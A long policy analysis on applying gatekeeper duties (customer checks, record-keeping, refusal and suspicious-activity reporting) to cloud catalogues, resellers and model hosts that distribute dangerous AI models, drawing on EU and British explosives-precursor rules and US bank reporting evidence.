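# Duties on intermediaries that distribute dangerous AI models

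## What are the duties, and who stands between a model and its users?

Some laws place duties on a business because it connects a supplier with customers, whether or not it made the product. In several trades in dangerous goods, sellers and brokers must check buyers, turn away doubtful ones and report suspicious orders to the authorities. In the European Union these duties also apply to online marketplaces that never own the chemicals their sellers offer. Capable AI models often reach users through similar intermediaries, such as cloud companies, resellers and download sites. Whether comparable duties could work for them depends on what each one knows about the user and what it can do about misuse.

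### Two purchases

Suppose a cleaning firm orders concentrated hydrogen peroxide, which bleaches and disinfects, from a seller on an online marketplace. The chemical is also an explosives precursor, meaning that someone can misuse it to make explosives. EU law restricts sales to the general public, so the seller has to verify that the firm is a professional user, and the firm states what it wants the chemical for. The seller and the marketplace may each refuse the order if it looks wrong. According to a summary by the European Parliament, they must report a transaction within 24 hours of considering it suspicious.

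Now suppose the firm's software team wants a capable AI model. It opens Amazon Bedrock, a catalogue where Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells access to models from many developers. Customers had to activate each model by hand until October 2025, when AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025) announced immediate access by default in all commercial regions. The team needs a valid payment method and the right account permissions. Its first request to a third-party model starts a subscription in the background, and according to AWS's *Request access to models*, requests may succeed before AWS has finished setting it up.

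First-time customers for models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, also fill in a form with their company name, website, industry, intended use, and whether the users will be inside or outside the company. A student without a company website can enter a GitHub profile instead. AWS grants access as soon as the customer submits the form, which leaves no time for a person to check the answers. Customers who call the same models through a newer address, the bedrock-mantle endpoint, don't need the form. AWS is stricter in GovCloud, its separate regions for US government work, where the answers determine whether the customer gets access.

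### Six duties

The law on dangerous goods combines several obligations, which are worth considering separately because a business can be well placed to meet one and very poorly placed to meet another.

- To inform is to tell the next party in the chain which restrictions and obligations come with the product. A chemical supplier, for example, must tell a business customer that suspicious transactions, disappearances and thefts are reportable.
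- To identify the customer is to establish who the customer is and who controls it.
- To verify the stated purpose is to learn what the customer wants the product for and to test the answer against something other than the customer's word.
- To keep records is to hold the results of these checks, and the details of the transaction, for long enough that someone can look back at them.
- To refuse is to decline a sale or, where the product is a continuing service, to end it.
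- To report is to send an authority a suspicious-activity report, a notice that a transaction or a pattern of use gives reasonable grounds to suspect a crime.

Identification and verification of purpose together make up a customer check, which bankers call "know your customer" or KYC.

The Bedrock purchase contains traces of all six duties. The customer accepts the developer's licence terms by making a first request, which does little to inform them. To identify the customer, AWS has a payment method and perhaps a company name. It asks for a purpose for some models but normally does not verify it before granting access. The October 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* provides for keeping all traffic to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, for up to 30 days, but exempts some eligible business customers until the end of the year. AWS can suspend a customer who breaks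 the terms or does not answer questions. The only reports to outside bodies that it describes there concern apparent child sexual abuse material. A customer who seemed to be preparing a chemical attack might lose access, but AWS does not describe any step for reporting the case to the police.

Most of this rests on AWS's own terms, which can change quickly. In June 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described a fully automated system in which nobody reviewed customers' requests and AWS did not store them. By October, AWS was storing traffic for some models, and its staff could review Fable traffic that the automated system had flagged. The terms may also vary by region, which could explain part of the difference. A statutory duty would mainly add minimum requirements that a company could not weaken on its own and an authority to receive reports.

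### Why some models count as dangerous

A model is dangerous here if a single customer could use it to do serious harm that they could not readily do without it. The capabilities that cause most concern are finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems and helping someone make a biological weapon. Both also have legitimate uses, since security testers look for the same weaknesses as attackers, and vaccine researchers study pathogens that could be used as weapons.

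Dangerous models pose a different problem from the harmful content that online platforms have long dealt with. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, argue that models are tools as well as content. An abusive image may distress the people who see it, but someone can connect an image model to an automated system and produce such images endlessly. The model need not be designed for harm, because a capable user can build on a general-purpose one. An intermediary therefore learns less from inspecting a model than it would from inspecting a banned book or a forged banknote. Much of the danger depends on who is using the model and for what, which a customer check is meant to find out.

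Companies already appear to sort their models by risk. As of November 2026, the table of models in Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* lists Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 as open to all Bedrock customers, and Claude Mythos 5 and 5.1 as having limited availability and requiring verification. Such an arrangement is usually called trusted access when it gives vetted customers capabilities that the public does not get. AWS also varies its record-keeping by model. It keeps all traffic for the two Fable models. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only the traffic flagged by its classifiers, which are programs that label requests and answers by type of harm, and it exempts four OpenAI models from even that. These rules are weak evidence of how much damage a model could do, since a company may restrict a product out of caution or for commercial reasons. They are better evidence that it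 is practical to apply different controls to different models.

### Why put duties on someone other than the wrongdoer?

The law normally punishes the person who does the harm. The standard justification for placing duties on someone else comes from the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman. His *Gatekeepers* (1986) examines liability for private parties who neither commit the misconduct nor chiefly benefit from it, but who can disrupt it by refusing to cooperate. His main examples are accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. If a company needs audited accounts to sell its shares, an auditor who refuses to sign can stop a fraudulent sale before any investor loses money.

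The internet made the argument more attractive to regulators. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) explains that the internet let individuals do substantial harm from a distance, and that many of them were hard to find and too poor to be worth suing. The US Congress first tried to be tougher on the individuals. The No Electronic Theft Act of 1997 allowed prosecution of people who wilfully shared copyrighted works without permission, even if they sought no profit. According to Zittrain, this was not enough to bring copying back to its earlier level because there was no matching investment in enforcement.

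Kraakman did not think that gatekeeper liability was always a good idea. He set out four conditions for it, which Zittrain quotes, and he also counted the costs to innocent third parties. Put as questions about AI models, they give five tests:

1. Deterrence. Is the misuse serious, and do penalties that a state can realistically impose on the misuser fail to prevent it? Someone who is anonymous, abroad or ready to die in an attack has little to fear from a court.
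2. Incentives. Would the business do too little without a legal duty?
3. Reliability. Can the business prevent the misuse "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers"? If a refused customer can get an equally capable model elsewhere in five minutes, the refusal achieves very little.
4. Detection. Can a legal rule induce the business to notice misuse at reasonable cost?
5. Innocent users. How much delay, expense, exposure or wrongful refusal does the duty impose on people who have done nothing wrong?

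Companies that sell access to AI models have incentives both to monitor for misuse and to avoid doing so. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) suggests that they might monitor voluntarily, chiefly to protect their reputation and enforce their own terms. The paper also suggests that they might hold back because customers may object to surveillance of sensitive work, and because a company that monitors may become liable for what it finds. The paper predates today's general-purpose models, but the same incentives seem to apply. Companies will probably guard against misuse that embarrasses them and be less eager to run costly checks that drive customers to a competitor.

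Online gatekeeping has most often had trouble with reliability. Early file-sharing services had a central website or company that a court could shut down. Zittrain describes how newer peer-to-peer software removed that layer, so that users exchanged files with no intermediary to blame. He expected regulators to turn next to software developers and ask for programs that someone could recall or modify after users had obtained them. Downloadable AI models raise much the same difficulty, and the file itself may also be dangerous.

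There are also objections to the theory as a whole. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017), an article on corporate wrongdoing, argues that gatekeeper liability makes sense only if adding it deters misconduct at lower cost than relying on direct liability for individuals and firms, and that showing this to sceptical policymakers is close to impossible. The objection is weaker where the harm is catastrophic and the culprit is beyond reach, because direct liability deters poorly in such cases. Even so, a company's ability to stop some misuse is not enough to show that it should have a legal duty to do so. Laidlaw's *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* (2010) criticises the traditional theory for treating the people gatekeepers screen as possible sources of misconduct and neglecting their rights to privacy and free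 expression. This criticism matters more for models than for chemicals such as peroxide, because a duty to monitor a model's users might interfere with what they may read or ask, while refusing to sell a chemical does not.

Kraakman also distinguished three roles, which Zittrain summarises, that correspond fairly well to the duties. A whistleblower alerts the authorities, which is the duty to report. A bouncer turns away customers who fail simple criteria, which is refusal after a customer check. A chaperone has a long relationship with the client and can watch and influence what the client does. A chemical seller is mostly a bouncer, because it can't see what happens to the chemical after the sale. Whether an AI business can be a chaperone depends on how the model reaches the user.

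### Six routes from a model to a user

A trained model consists of its weights, which are numbers learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. A business can distribute a model in two basic ways. It can keep the weights on its own machines and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers. This is a continuing service that the operator can monitor and end. The business can also let others download the weights, which is a one-time transfer. A model whose weights anyone may download is called an open-weight model.

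Besides the cloud companies already described, four kinds of business can stand between a model's developer and its users. An inference provider runs models, often ones made by others, and sells access to them. A reseller buys API access and sells it to its own customers, sometimes through a gateway that routes requests to many models. An application company builds a product, such as a tutoring service, that sends its users' requests to a model. A model host stores weights that others have uploaded and offers them for download. The table shows the usual position on each route, which depends mostly on where the model runs and who holds the account, though contracts can change the details.

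| Route | Who sees the user's identity | Who sees the requests | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model provider's own API | The model provider, as far as its sign-up checks go | The model provider | The model provider |
| Cloud catalogue | The cloud company | The cloud company; on Bedrock, not the model provider | The cloud company |
| Inference provider | The inference provider | The inference provider | The inference provider, but only on its own service |
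| Reseller | The reseller; the company running the model may see only the reseller's account | The reseller and the company running the model | The reseller for one customer; the company running the model for the whole reseller |
| Application built on an API | The application company, if users must sign in | The application company and the company running the model | The application company for one user; the company running the model for the whole application |
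| Download from a model host | The host, if it requires an account | Only the user, on the user's own machine | The host for new downloads; nobody for existing copies |

A company that sells access to its own model through its own API is strictly speaking a supplier, not an intermediary, and resembles the chemical seller more than the marketplace. The distinction matters a good deal for liability shields, which protect intermediaries from liability for what others sell or publish through them. It matters less for gatekeeper theory, which depends on whether a business can stop misconduct by withholding something the wrongdoer needs. Of everyone in the table, such a company is in the strongest position to do this. Javadi and colleagues list what it can potentially examine: account credentials, network address, the time, size and content of each request, and the model's answer. Because these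 companies bill by usage, they already collect some of this information.

In a cloud catalogue, the developer's knowledge and the customer's data can end up in different companies. AWS copies a developer's software into accounts that only its own Bedrock team controls, so the developer sees neither the logs nor the customers' requests and answers. Anthropic tells customers that its staff have no access to the infrastructure that runs Claude on bedrock-mantle. Businesses with confidential data want this separation, but it is awkward for the detection test, because the company that built the model and presumably knows most about its dangerous uses cannot see them happening and has to rely on AWS to notice. However, a customer can ask for up to 5 million input tokens (small units of text) per minute without Anthropic's approval, which suggests that larger volumes need it.

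Resellers and applications hide users in another way. The company running the model receives the text of the requests, but thousands of people may share one account. If one of them asks for help with malware, the company can block that request or close the whole account, which also cuts off the honest users. To remove only the culprit, it needs the business in the middle to know who that is. That business may be tiny, and Brown (2023) warns in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that some firms dealing directly with customers will lack the power, access or capability to address every risk. Brown therefore argues that regulators should require channels for passing information up and down the chain. A duty to inform would be one such channel, and requiring resellers to identify their customers would give them useful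 information to pass on.

A host can do little about a model once someone has downloaded it. Gorwa and Veale recount how Hugging Face, the best-known model host, dealt with GPT-4chan in 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher, had trained an existing open model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful message board and had let it post there over 30,000 times. Visitors to Hugging Face could download the model with one click or try it in a "playground" on the site. The company's chief executive first suggested keeping the model up with more warnings but removing the playground and one-click features. Hugging Face later blocked access completely. While the playground was running, Hugging Face was in effect also an inference provider, because requests passed through its service and it could stop them. Blocking the download prevented new copies but did not affect those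 people already had.

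## How must online marketplaces handle explosives precursors?

The cleaning firm's order for hydrogen peroxide comes under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148*, which has applied directly in every member state since 1 February 2021. A 2013 regulation already limited sales to the public and required sellers to report suspicious ones. The 2019 regulation gives online marketplaces duties of their own. The seller has to check the buyer, while the marketplace only has to help ensure that the seller does so. Both have the same duty to notice and report suspicious orders.

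### Two lists of chemicals and a ban

The regulation sorts chemicals into two annexes, which had nine substances each in the original version. A substance in Annex I, such as peroxide, is a *restricted* explosives precursor only when it is stronger than a limit set for that substance. Annex II lists substances, including several fertiliser ingredients, that anyone may buy but that sellers still have to watch. *Regulated* explosives precursors include the substances in both annexes at any strength, except in complex mixtures that contain very little of them. Customer checks apply only to restricted precursors, but the duty to report suspicious transactions applies to all regulated precursors, including weak peroxide.

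Article 5 forbids supplying restricted precursors to members of the general public, even free of charge, and forbids the public to import, possess or use them. A buyer's status depends on the purpose of the purchase, so a company buying a precursor for something unconnected with its trade counts as a member of the public. A professional user must have "a demonstrable need" for the substance in its work. An accountancy firm would presumably not qualify to buy concentrated peroxide just because it is a registered business.

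Member states may make an exception by licensing members of the public to buy some restricted precursors, up to a second, higher limit. The licensing authority considers whether the applicant needs the substance, whether a weaker product would do, how the applicant will store it, and whether the applicant has criminal convictions anywhere in the Union. A licence lasts at most three years. Four of the nine original Annex I substances became ineligible for licences because legislators saw no legitimate private use for them. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* described licensing regimes in eight countries and outright bans in most of the others. An online seller therefore has to know which country a private buyer lives in to tell whether any sale is allowed.

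The Commission can add substances to Annex II and adjust the limits in Annex I through a relatively quick procedure, with an even faster one for emergencies, but it cannot add new substances to the restricted list this way. It is therefore easier to make sellers watch for a newly worrying chemical than to ban its sale across the Union. A member state that can't wait may restrict a substance on its own territory, but the Commission can make it withdraw the restriction if the Commission finds it unjustified.

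### Who counts as a seller and who as a marketplace?

The regulation calls a seller an "economic operator", which Article 3(10) defines as any person or body that makes regulated precursors available on the market, offline or online, including on online marketplaces. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2020), a company outside the EU that supplies customers inside it is also covered.

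Article 3(11) defines an "online marketplace" as the provider of an intermediary service through which economic operators can conclude online contracts for regulated precursors with their customers. The contract may be made on the marketplace's own website or on a seller's website that uses computing services the marketplace provides. A company can therefore owe marketplace duties for sales on another business's website, even if the customers there have never heard of the company.

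The preamble excludes marketplaces from the definition of an economic operator because they are "mere intermediaries". A marketplace that also sells chemicals from its own warehouse seems to be an economic operator for those sales, because it supplies the product. The same company could therefore have the full set of duties for peroxide it sells itself and the shorter set for peroxide that other sellers list on its site.

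The table sets the two groups of duties side by side, with the articles they come from.

| Stage | Seller | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Tells businesses that resell the product about the restrictions and reporting duties; instructs its own sales staff (Article 7(1) and (2)) | Takes measures to ensure that its sellers know their obligations (Article 7(3)) |
| Checking the buyer | Obtains identity, trade and intended use, or checks a private buyer's licence (Article 8(1) and (2)) | Takes measures to help ensure that sellers do so (Article 8(5)) |
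| Judging the purpose | Assesses whether the intended use fits the buyer's trade (Article 8(3)) | Only the same duty to help |
| Keeping records | Keeps the buyer's information for 18 months after the transaction (Article 8(4)) | Only the same duty to help |
| Detecting | Has procedures to detect suspicious transactions (Article 9(2)) | The same |
| Refusing | Must not supply an unlicensed member of the public (Article 5); may refuse a suspicious transaction (Article 9(4)) | May refuse a suspicious transaction (Article 9(4)) |
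| Reporting an order | Reports within 24 hours of considering it suspicious (Article 9(4)) | The same |
| Reporting a theft or loss | Reports significant cases within 24 hours of detection (Article 9(5)) | None |

### One order, from listing to report

Suppose a small wholesaler wants to list concentrated peroxide. Its supplier should already have told it, perhaps on a label or in the safety data sheet, that the public may not buy the product freely. The marketplace must also make sure that the wholesaler knows the rules. The European Commission suggests doing this when a seller signs up, or with alert messages. The wholesaler must instruct its sales staff and be able to prove to inspectors that it did. The marketplace has no matching duty to train its own staff in the sales rules.

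The regulation also does not require the marketplace to vet the wholesaler before the listing appears. The EU may be stricter about chemicals used to make illegal drugs. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade*, two committees of the European Parliament backed draft rules by 85 votes to four in autumn 2026 that would require marketplaces to verify a seller's authorisation before a listing goes live. Those rules are not yet law.

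When the cleaning firm places its order, the wholesaler must ask the firm's representative for proof of identity. It must also ask for the firm's name, address, trade, and tax or company number, and what the firm wants the peroxide for. The regulation has a standard form for this, the customer's statement, which member states may adopt. The Commission also wants the seller to check that the representative is authorised to buy for the firm. It gives the example of a university student who knows the university's address and tax number and talks convincingly about the chemical, but probably has no authority to order it.

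The wholesaler then judges whether the intended use fits the firm's trade. Cleaning firms bleach and disinfect, so this order passes. The test is fairly weak because it compares two of the customer's own statements. Sellers can get some independent confirmation by looking up a European tax number in a public database, but a dishonest employee at a real cleaning firm would still pass. The check probably works better against people with no plausible business.

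At this stage, the marketplace's role is to help the seller verify the customer. It could, for instance, provide a tool for checking licences or easy access to the customer's statement. The Commission says explicitly that the seller remains responsible for the verification. This holds even if a courier also inspects the documents at the door, which the Commission recommends when the buyer and seller never meet. The seller has to record that it verified the identity document and how.

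If the wholesaler has verified the firm within the past year, it can skip the questions unless the new order differs significantly from earlier ones. Suppose the firm returns after three months, wants far more peroxide than before and gives a new delivery address. The Commission lists a new delivery address and a larger amount with no logical explanation as signs of a significant deviation, so the wholesaler has to ask again, and this time the buyer is vague about the purpose.

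Article 9 lists grounds for suspicion that fit such a case. They concern a customer who:

- seems unclear about the intended use
- seems unfamiliar with that use or cannot plausibly explain it
- wants quantities, combinations or concentrations that are uncommon for legitimate purposes
- will not provide proof of identity, address or professional status
- insists on unusual ways of paying, such as large amounts of cash

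None of these signs is conclusive. The European Union defines a transaction as suspicious when there are reasonable grounds to suspect that someone intends to use the substance to make explosives illegally. The seller has to consider all the circumstances, and the Commission warns against applying the signs in a discriminatory way.

The threshold for reporting is a little unclear. Article 8(3) requires sellers to report a transaction when they have reasonable grounds to doubt that the intended use is legitimate, which is a lower bar than suspecting a bomb. For example, a buyer might want peroxide for a private project and pretend that it's for work. The Commission's guidelines tie reporting to suspicion of explosives in one place, but a page later they extend it to any use that is inconsistent with the buyer's trade. A cautious seller would report in both cases.

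Questioning the buyer is the seller's job, and most of the listed grounds come out that way. The marketplace may never see that exchange, but it can see patterns across sellers. If the firm had bought small amounts from five wholesalers, each would have handled an unremarkable order, and only the marketplace could easily have added them up. The Commission suggests automated searches for the chemicals' names, suspicious combinations and repeated purchases by one customer. It also suggests reviewing past sales every week or month and giving sellers a button to alert the marketplace. Trained staff should review what the software flags.

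These are suggestions. The regulation itself requires "appropriate, reasonable and proportionate" procedures, adapted to the setting of the sale, and the Commission accepts that what is appropriate depends partly on a business's size and means. According to the preamble, the duties should not amount to general monitoring, and a marketplace with suitable procedures should not be liable under the regulation for a suspicious transaction that those procedures miss.

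Both businesses may refuse the vague buyer, but neither has to do so just because the order is suspicious. The Commission justifies this discretion using the example of shops, where an assistant should not have to risk confronting a dangerous customer and can report the sale afterwards. That reasoning is much less persuasive for a marketplace, whose staff never meet the customer. However, the wholesaler cannot lawfully supply the product if the buyer turns out to be an unlicensed member of the public.

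Both must report suspicious transactions, even if the sale never went through. They report to the national contact point of the member state where the customer made or attempted the transaction, and must include the customer's identity, if possible, and all the details that made them suspicious. Contact points must be available around the clock. Finding the right one takes some care, because Germany alone lists 16, one for each state's criminal police office.

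The 24 hours begin when the seller or marketplace considers the transaction suspicious, so they never begin if nobody looks at the order. The deadline therefore does little to make a careless business faster, and much depends on how well the detection procedures work. The records help when everyone misses a suspicious purchase. Because someone may make a device long after buying the ingredients, the wholesaler must keep the firm's information for 18 months and show it to inspectors or police on request.

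In Kraakman's terms, the seller is the bouncer and the marketplace is mainly a whistleblower. That division seems reasonable for chemicals, because the seller handles the product and can question the buyer, while the marketplace sees the traffic of many sellers. Its weakness is that a marketplace can meet all its duties while hosting a seller who checks nobody, if it informed the seller, offered some help and ran decent detection procedures.

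### What happens to those who break the rules?

The regulation sets no fines. Article 13 requires member states to set penalties that are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", so a marketplace operating across the Union faces different penalty rules in each country. Latvia, for example, relies on its criminal law and its code of administrative infringements. National authorities are responsible for inspections, and the regulation requires governments to give them the resources and powers they need.

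Some governments have been slow to pass supporting legislation. Bulgaria, Czechia, Poland and Romania were still developing new laws in November 2025, according to a European Commission list, nearly five years after the regulation began to apply. Bulgaria's government approved a bill in 2026 that introduces controls on marketplaces, according to the Bulgarian news site Novinata.bg's *Затягат контрола върху вещества за производство на експлозиви заради заплахата от тероризъм*. The bill includes administrative penalties for companies that sell banned precursors to consumers or fail to report. The duties already applied in Bulgaria, because EU regulations take effect without national legislation, but the bill suggests that national enforcement lagged behind.

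### The British version

Great Britain regulates the same trade under the Poisons Act 1972. Its marketplace duties come from the UK Government's *Control of Explosives Precursors and Poisons Regulations 2023* (2023), which took effect in England, Wales and Scotland on 1 October 2023. According to the Home Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Control of Explosives Precursors and Poisons Regulations 2023* (2023), they followed a detailed review of the existing controls. The regime also covers poisons, and it uses different terms from the EU's. Its "regulated" precursors correspond roughly to the EU's restricted ones, and its "reportable" precursors to those in the EU's Annex II. The 2023 changes moved several chemicals from the reportable lists to the regulated ones.

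A private buyer of a regulated substance needs a Home Office licence and photographic identification, according to *Precursors What you need to know*, a guide from the retailers' association Bira. Business customers need no licence, but the seller must obtain their details, including photographic identification, and be reasonably satisfied that the purchase fits their trade. The British list of details to ask for does not include the intended use, while the EU list does. The seller keeps the record for 18 months and can rely on it for repeat sales during that time, but must still consider whether each purchase makes sense.

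A marketplace, in the 2023 regulations, is any software through which people other than its operator can sell goods. Its operator is whoever controls access to it and its contents. The operator has to do three things:

1. It must take "all reasonably practicable measures" to inform sellers about their obligations and the offences for ignoring them.
2. It must take all such measures to identify transactions that would give it reasonable grounds for suspicion.
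3. It must report a suspicious transaction within 24 hours of forming the belief that it is suspicious, and pass on information it holds that could help identify both the customer and the seller.

The requirement to help identify the seller is useful because the authorities may then notice when one shop keeps appearing in reports. EU law explicitly requires only the customer's identity, but a marketplace would have to mention the seller if the seller's conduct was one of the reasons for its suspicion.

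On paper, the British duty to look for suspicious orders seems heavier than the EU's. "All reasonably practicable measures" sounds more demanding than proportionate procedures, and the 2023 regulations do not explicitly rule out general monitoring. But they also do not require marketplaces to help sellers verify buyers. Breaching any of the British duties is a criminal offence for both marketplaces and sellers, whereas the EU lets each member state decide whether a breach is a crime.

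British enforcement guidance focuses more on sellers than on marketplaces. The Home Office (2024) asks trading standards officers, the local officials who enforce consumer law, to refer doubtful sellers to it and encourages them to report confirmed offences to the police. Its example of an offence is a sale to an unlicensed member of the public, which an officer can establish by looking at a single sale. To show that a marketplace did not take every reasonably practicable measure, the officer would have to know how its detection system works.

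### Do sellers and marketplaces comply?

There is little public evidence, and almost all of it concerns sellers in general under the 2013 regulation. According to a European Parliament summary of the Commission's report on those rules, the Commission found that member states had seen more reports of suspicious transactions, disappearances and thefts. This is mildly encouraging, because sellers can only report if they know they should. However, the number would also rise if more criminals were trying to buy or if nervous sellers reported harmless customers. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how many reports led to an investigation that found something.

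The same report found that authorities struggled to inform all the businesses in the supply chain, because there were so many, and had trouble enforcing the rules on internet sales. The finding about internet sales is the closest thing to evidence about marketplaces, but it doesn't show how well they behaved, because internet sales also include those from sellers' own websites.

The European Commission proposed the current regulation in April 2018, together with a *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2018). In its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)209* (2018), the Commission acknowledged that member states were applying the rules differently and that businesses' obligations were ambiguous. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2018) concluded that the Commission's evaluation and consultation had confirmed significant challenges. The legislators wrote more bluntly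 in the preamble to the final regulation that the earlier controls had "not adequately prevented criminals from acquiring explosives precursors".

Later attacks partly support this. The first regulation began to apply in September 2014, and the European Commission lists five attacks between 2015 and 2019, in Paris, Brussels, Manchester, London and Lyon, in which terrorists used homemade explosives. The controls therefore had gaps, but these attacks can't show how many others the controls prevented. The list also doesn't specify whether the attackers bought their precursors from shops, websites or marketplaces.

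Evidence on the current rules should in principle be better. Since February 2022, member states have had to send the Commission yearly figures on reports of suspicious transactions, thefts and losses, on licences, and on inspections. They have to separate online from offline activity for reports and inspections, but this still won't isolate marketplaces, because a seller's own web shop is online too. The inspection figures must include the number of economic operators covered, but marketplaces, as intermediaries, are not economic operators, so the required count won't show whether a government inspected any of them.

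There appear to be no public totals or test-purchase results that would show how well marketplaces comply. In a test purchase, an inspector poses as a customer who should not get the product and checks whether the seller asks the right questions. This works well for a shop or a web seller. A marketplace would need a slightly different test, such as a series of small orders, placed with several cooperating sellers, that look suspicious only when added together. Inspectors could then check whether a report reaches the contact point, and whether it arrives within a day of the marketplace flagging the orders.

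The formal evaluation was due by 2 February 2026. In November 2025 the Commission said it was still under way, and it does not appear to have published the results since. The consultation ran from 31 March to 23 June 2025, and the European Commission's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* asked for views on the regulation's effectiveness, costs, benefits and effect on fundamental rights. The Commission already intends to revise the rules. According to a July 2024 notice reproduced in Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*, a Norwegian page that follows EU legislation, the revision would fix the shortcomings that the evaluation identifies and might cover other high-risk chemicals. The British government must publish its first review of the 2023 regulations before 1 October 2028.

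## How well do buyer checks and suspicious-activity reports work in other trades?

The public evidence on explosives precursors is too thin to show whether checks on buyers stop anyone. Other trades provide more evidence. Banks check customers and report suspicious transactions on a very large scale. American drug wholesalers have had to report suspicious orders since the early 1970s, yet the country still received far more opioid painkillers than its patients needed. Companies that make DNA to order screen both the order and the customer, mostly without being legally required to, and researchers have tested how well they do it.

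### How a bank checks a customer

People who want customer checks for AI often take banking as their model. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), for example, proposes a version for companies that rent out computing power. In the United States, banks' duties to check customers and report suspicious activity come mainly from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, administers the act and collects the reports.

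When the customer is a company, the bank has to identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. According to National Law Review's *FinCEN’s Proposed CDD Rule*, that means everyone who owns 25% or more of the company, directly or indirectly, and one person with significant responsibility for running it. The bank verifies these people's identities, but it may take the customer's word that they own or control the company unless it knows of facts that reasonably cast doubt on that claim.

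This leaves a gap, because a criminal can name a willing friend with a genuine passport. An official register of owners would give banks and police another record to compare with the customer's answer, although a company could lie to the register too. The United States built such a register and then largely abandoned it. A March 2025 rule exempted about 99% of the entities that had to report their owners, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Six federal agencies had trial access, and their searches fell sharply in October 2024 and generally stayed low through March 2026. FinCEN has since ended the reporting requirement for US companies, as Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* explains. Banks still have to ask customers about ownership, but they have less to check the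 answers against.

Banks also have to check ownership less often. They used to repeat the check for each new account. Since February 2026 they have only had to do it when a customer opens a first account, when new facts cast doubt on the earlier answers, or when their own risk procedures call for it. FinCEN proposed in November 2026 to write this into the regulation.

After the opening check, the bank builds a risk profile of the customer and monitors the account against it. Daily cash takings are normal for a shop but may look unusual for a consultant who suddenly starts having them. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an overhaul the agency proposed in April, which would require banks to assess the risks of their products, customers, sales channels and locations, and direct more effort to the riskier ones. In return, FinCEN generally would not punish a bank with a properly designed programme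 unless the bank had failed to carry it out in a significant or systemic way. The plan was still a proposal in late October, when *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) reported a debate about whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker.

### What happens to the reports?

A bank's software flags unusual transactions, and its staff investigate the alerts and file a suspicious-activity report on those they cannot explain. The bank must report suspected crimes starting at $5,000 or $25,000, depending on the offence and whether it can identify a suspect, and must report misconduct by insiders at any amount. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million of these reports in the year to September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. They also filed 21.5 million currency transaction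 reports, which are automatic notices of cash transactions above $10,000 and don't imply suspicion.

The two kinds of report are easy to confuse in arguments about waste. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to access only about 5.4% of the cash reports filed between 2014 and 2023. Banks file those reports mechanically on ordinary customers, so the figure is weak evidence of how often investigators use the reports that bank employees write because something looked wrong.

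The best-known figure on suspicious-activity reports comes from the Bank Policy Institute, an association of large US banks. The banks surveyed for its study *Getting to Effectiveness* reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 suspicious-activity reports. Among the banks that kept count, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If that share applied to every report in the survey, roughly one alert in 600 would have led an investigator to contact the bank. This is a rough estimate because the banks that kept count may not be typical.

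The authorities reply that investigators use many reports without contacting the bank. Officials made more than 63.9 million searches of the data in fiscal 2025, most of them through their agencies' own systems. FinCEN also publishes figures on criminal investigations by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. Of the cases opened that year, 88.6% had at least one bank report of some kind associated with the main subject, but only 11.7% began with a report.

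The higher of those two percentages shows that a report usually exists for someone the tax investigators are pursuing, which may not mean much when filers submit more than 26 million suspicion and cash reports a year. The lower one is much better evidence that reports reveal crimes nobody was looking into, and one case in nine is a respectable result. However, tax investigators work on the kind of crime that leaves traces in bank accounts. At the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), 38.8% of active investigations into complex financial crime were linked to a report of either kind, compared with 15.1% of those into international terrorism.

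None of this shows what share of suspicious-activity reports turn out to be useful. FinCEN's table for five FBI programmes adds up to about 20,000 reports on people under investigation, or about 0.4% of the year's filings. Hundreds of other agencies also search the data, so the true share is probably much higher. According to GRC World Forums, a United Nations panel said that authorities in the European Union use just over 10% of reports on average, a share unchanged since 2006.

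Investigators find the reports useful. In a survey of six federal agencies for GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), more than 72% of investigators, analysts and prosecutors had used bank reports between 2015 and 2018, most often to find new suspects or expand a case. But this figure counts the people who use the database, not the reports they use, so the database could be valuable to nearly every investigator even if nobody ever opens most of the reports.

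FinCEN's own survey is weaker evidence. In fiscal 2025, 91% of respondents found the data valuable for detecting and deterring crime, but FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit the survey's usefulness. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) put the response rates of earlier rounds at between 2% and 10%. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, instead uses the IRS figures to claim that the reports have become less valuable four years in a row, and points to the small share of IRS investigations that begin with one. But that share covers only one agency, and it could also fall because investigators are finding more leads elsewhere.

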